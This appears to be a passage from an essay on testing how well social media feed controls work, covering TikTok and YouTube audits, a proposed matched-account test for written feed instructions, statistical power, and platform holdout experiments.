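People can also underrate a control. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed everyone the same posts but offered only half the participants a filter. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. Yet people who chose to filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who were not offered the choice, perhaps because choosing the filter had raised their expectations.

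### Getting rid of a topic on TikTok

The most careful recent audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), concerns buttons rather than written instructions. It tested two ways to get rid of a topic on TikTok's main feed: skipping its videos, and marking them "Not Interested", an option users can reach only through the Share menu or by pressing and holding a video.

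The researchers ran automated accounts on simulated phones, with five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each run, one account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching only those on the topic. Videos on the topic soon made up 38% to 44.5% of the feed, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything. The researchers then copied the account's viewing history into several new accounts by sending TikTok a record of the same views, so they could compare accounts with the same history but different behavior from then on.

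In a first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that used "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. "Not Interested" reduced the unwanted topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the 15 main runs, and the other five showed no clear difference. The accounts in these runs watched each unwanted video before marking it, so the button also had to counteract the effect of that view. It might work better for someone who presses it at once.

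After another 200 videos, some accounts started watching the topic again while their twins kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that had started watching again then got significantly more of the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
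| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

These counts leave out small relapses. If the twin saw 10 cooking videos out of 200, the other account had to see about 25 before the difference counted. The relapses show that new behaviour can outweigh an earlier request, but not that "Not Interested" wears off by itself, because the accounts had gone back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues measured time in videos rather than days, so their study can't show how many weeks a rejection lasts. They also didn't test TikTok's keyword filters or topic sliders, and they warn that real users have more varied interests and are less persistent than the test accounts.

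### One YouTube button, two very different results

An older and much larger study used real people. For *Does This Button Work?*, a report for the non-profit Mozilla, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) gave volunteers a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. When someone pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals or, for a control group, nothing. Over almost seven months, 6,147 of the 22,722 participants rejected at least one video, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. Research assistants judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

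| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Unwanted videos also came back. In one example Mozilla published, a user rejected a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough and broke her bones, but got many similar medical stories over the next three months.

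Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a far better result for the same "Not interested" button. Their automated accounts watched 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic, then repeatedly rejected recommendations from channels on that topic. This removed 88% of such recommendations from the home page on average, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

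The two results, 11% and 88%, are compatible. Mozilla's participants might press the button once and then go on watching similar videos, while the automated accounts pressed it repeatedly and did little else. The studies also defined an unwanted video differently, one by its resemblance to a single video and the other by a list of channels. So a figure for how well a control works means little unless we also know how many times people used it, what else they did and what counted as a failure.

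YouTube objected to Mozilla's standard. According to 9to5Google, a spokesperson said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair defence of a button under one video, but it is much weaker when a user has explicitly asked to exclude a whole topic, for example by typing "no politics".

No independent group seems to have audited the written-request features on Threads, Instagram or Facebook. The accuracy figure that Xu and colleagues gave for Meta's system came from the company's own tests of one component.

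### A test that outsiders could run

The following procedure combines methods from these audits, but nobody seems to have used it on written instructions.

1. Define a violation before starting. For "no politics", decide how to treat borderline posts such as the fans' protest against a sponsor, so that the platform can't dispute the definition after seeing the result.

2. Create several sets of four matched accounts that follow the same people and have the same viewing history. One account gets the instruction and two get none. The fourth gets an irrelevant instruction, such as "more pottery", which shows whether any request at all changes the amount of politics.

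3. Run the accounts at the same time and make them behave identically, for example by watching every post for three seconds. In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok's advertising, researchers ran paired accounts in parallel for an hour a day. This way, a big news event affects every account equally.

4. Sample the feeds for a few days before the instruction and for one or two weeks after it. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) followed its accounts for 15 days. Threads requests last at most a week, so the tester would have to renew them.

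5. Label every post without knowing which account received it. A language model can do most of the work if people check a sample, but it should not be the model that ranks the feed, since it would repeat the ranker's mistakes.

6. Withdraw the instruction and continue sampling for as long again.

Suppose the accounts without an instruction get 20 political posts per 100 and the instructed account gets 7. The instruction has removed 13 of 20, or 65%. If 10 of the 80 posts the user would have wanted are also missing, it has removed 12.5% of the wanted content too. A tester has to report both figures, because a ranker could remove 100% of political posts by showing nothing.

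The loss of wanted posts is easy to overlook because the ranker replaces them with others. In this example, the instructed feed contains 7 political posts, 70 of the original 80 wanted posts and 23 new ones, so a simple count would show non-political posts rising from 80 to 93. The tester has to check which individual posts have disappeared. Some may be missing for reasons other than the instruction, since two identical accounts rarely get identical feeds. If the second account without an instruction also lacks 8 of the first one's 80 wanted posts, the instruction probably explains only about 2 of the 10 missing posts. The platform could measure the loss much more exactly by ranking one candidate pool twice, with the instruction and without it.

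A hundred posts from each account are too few to measure the reduction precisely. With counts of 20 and 7, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 21% to 85%. With 1,000 posts each and the same proportions, the range narrows to between 55% and 73%. Posts from one account on one day tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest. For the same reason, sampling ten accounts is better than sampling one account for ten times as long.

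Labelling errors can also distort the result. If the labeller wrongly marks 5% of the non-political posts in both feeds as political, the counts rise to 24 and about 12, and the instruction seems to remove only about half of the political posts. If it instead misses a fifth of the political posts in both feeds, the counts fall to 16 and 5.6, and the reduction is still 65%.

If politics returns to 20 posts per 100 within a day of withdrawing the request, the instruction worked as a temporary filter. If it stays at 7, the request has probably changed the user's long-term profile, which would suit someone who wants less politics permanently but not someone who wanted a break for one weekend. As in the TikTok study, the tester should start watching political posts on some accounts at this point and not on others. Otherwise the tester can't separate the effect of ending the request from the effect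 of a change in behaviour.

A variation of this test could reveal something about the control weight, which platforms don't publish. Some accounts would ask for no politics but watch every political post to the end. If the instruction removes only 15% of political posts for these accounts, but 65% for accounts that treat all posts alike, predicted engagement is overriding much of the request.

Automated accounts have no friends or family, so they can't test requests about personal posts. Platforms may also detect and block these accounts. Volunteers with a browser extension can do some of the testing that automated accounts can't. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* presents one that can change a person's X feed without the company's help. But such extensions don't work in phone apps, where many people read their feeds.

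### Four outcomes that need different tests

A builder has to decide whether a test should measure how well the feed follows its user's instructions or how satisfied the user is with the result. The two can differ, because a user can regret an instruction that the feed followed or enjoy a feed that ignores their instructions.

| Outcome | What to find out | Suitable design | Misleading evidence |
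|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Whether the feed has more of what the user asked for and less of what they ruled out | Matched accounts, or one pool ranked twice | Users' impressions |
| Satisfaction at the time | Whether people like the feed while using it | Random assignment to a working box, a dud box or none | Ratings from people who know which feed is new |
| Endorsement weeks later | Whether people still want the instruction once they know its effects | A follow-up after a month or more | An instruction that nobody has changed |
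| Effects on society | Whether instructions change what people know, how they treat opponents or what authors write | Very large random experiments lasting many months | Small, short studies of volunteers |

Being offered control can please people by itself, so a test of satisfaction needs a comparison group whose instruction box does nothing. Participants would have to agree beforehand that their box might not work. Measuring satisfaction also doesn't replace measuring other outcomes. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) cites an experiment in which people could adjust the variety of their feeds, but the variety they perceived did not correlate with the variety they got.

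Counting the instructions that users leave in place is a poor way to measure whether they endorse them. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* suggests why. In its online experiment, a default setting led some people away from the option to see less sensitive content. When the researchers invited them to reconsider after browsing, they were no more likely to switch than people whose choice no default had influenced. A better test would let the instruction lapse for a random half of consenting users after a month, show everyone what it had removed, and count how many in that half write it again. The test should exclude instructions that protect someone from distress.

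Engagement can't substitute for testing whether a feed follows its instructions. Jonathan Stray, interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, argued that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. That is usually reasonable, but there are exceptions. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts from people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and those people spent less time on the platforms. From a separate survey experiment, the researchers concluded that more engagement doesn't necessarily mean greater welfare, since toxic posts also attract curiosity.

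Effects on society are the hardest to detect because they are likely to be small. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a good model for a long field test, found a change in polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. A simple comparison needs about 17,400 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. With 50 people in each group, the same comparison can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or larger, nearly twenty times the size of the change found. Measuring the same people before and after lowers the number needed, but 50 per group would still be too few.

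Low use makes the effect of an instruction box even harder to detect. Suppose 2% of the people offered the box use it, and it changes their attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations. The average change among everyone offered the box is then 0.002 standard deviations, which takes about 3.9 million people per group to detect. Researchers could instead recruit only people who want to write an instruction and make half of them wait. They would then need only about 1,600 people per group, but the result would apply only to people keen to control their feeds.

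Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment on Bluesky in which people saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much. The effects on their behavior there were modest, and the researchers note that Bluesky's users lean left. Two months was long enough to measure what people saw, but too short to show much about how they might change over years.

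Even a very large experiment can miss effects that spread between users. If "no politics" became a popular instruction, politicians might start posting about their personal lives instead, and users without an instruction would see those posts too. Comparing individuals with and without instructions would not reveal this change, because it would affect both groups. To detect it, a platform would have to introduce the instruction box in some towns or countries before others.

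### Public holdout experiments

Only platforms can run tests of this size. In a holdout experiment, a platform withholds a new feature from a group of users for a long time and compares them with everyone else. *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals from the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, would require platforms to run such experiments continuously, for at least 12 months each. Platforms would have to publish the combined results without identifying anyone, and an independent third party would audit the experiments. A version for countries outside the United States would also require platforms to measure and publish harms to groups at particular risk.

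The main argument for this is that short tests can give the wrong answer, as a two-week test would have done when YouTube demoted "trashy" videos. Holdouts also cover ordinary users on their phones instead of volunteers with browser extensions. Publishing the results would let outsiders check companies' claims that user control is good for people.

A likely objection is that a holdout gives some people a worse product for a year. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, made a similar argument against chronological feeds while Australia was consulting on whether to force platforms to offer them. He claimed that engagement can halve on such a feed and that satisfaction drops sharply, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. The objection is weaker for written instructions, because people without the box would keep their ordinary ranked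 feed. A published and audited holdout could also settle claims like Mosseri's.

This objection is stronger for people who need protection, since it would be cruel to make someone wait a year to ask for "nothing about pregnancy loss". A platform could let anyone leave the holdout on request and still count them in their original group, which would keep the comparison fair but make the measured effect smaller. Companies could also object to the cost of maintaining two versions of an app, or to giving rivals useful information. Publishing only combined results would reveal less to rivals, but it would also make it easier for the company to choose flattering measures, so the auditor should approve the measures before the experiment begins.

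The institute also wants platforms to have a duty to honour preferences. Its model bill, quoted in *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, would make them take "all reasonable steps" to keep a feed consistent with what users have asked for. A holdout alone can't show whether a platform is meeting that duty. People with the box and people without it might look the same after a year because the platform ignored every request, or because it followed every request but hardly anyone made one. An auditor would also need compliance figures for a random sample of real instructions, showing how much of the unwanted content each one removed and how much wanted content it also removed.
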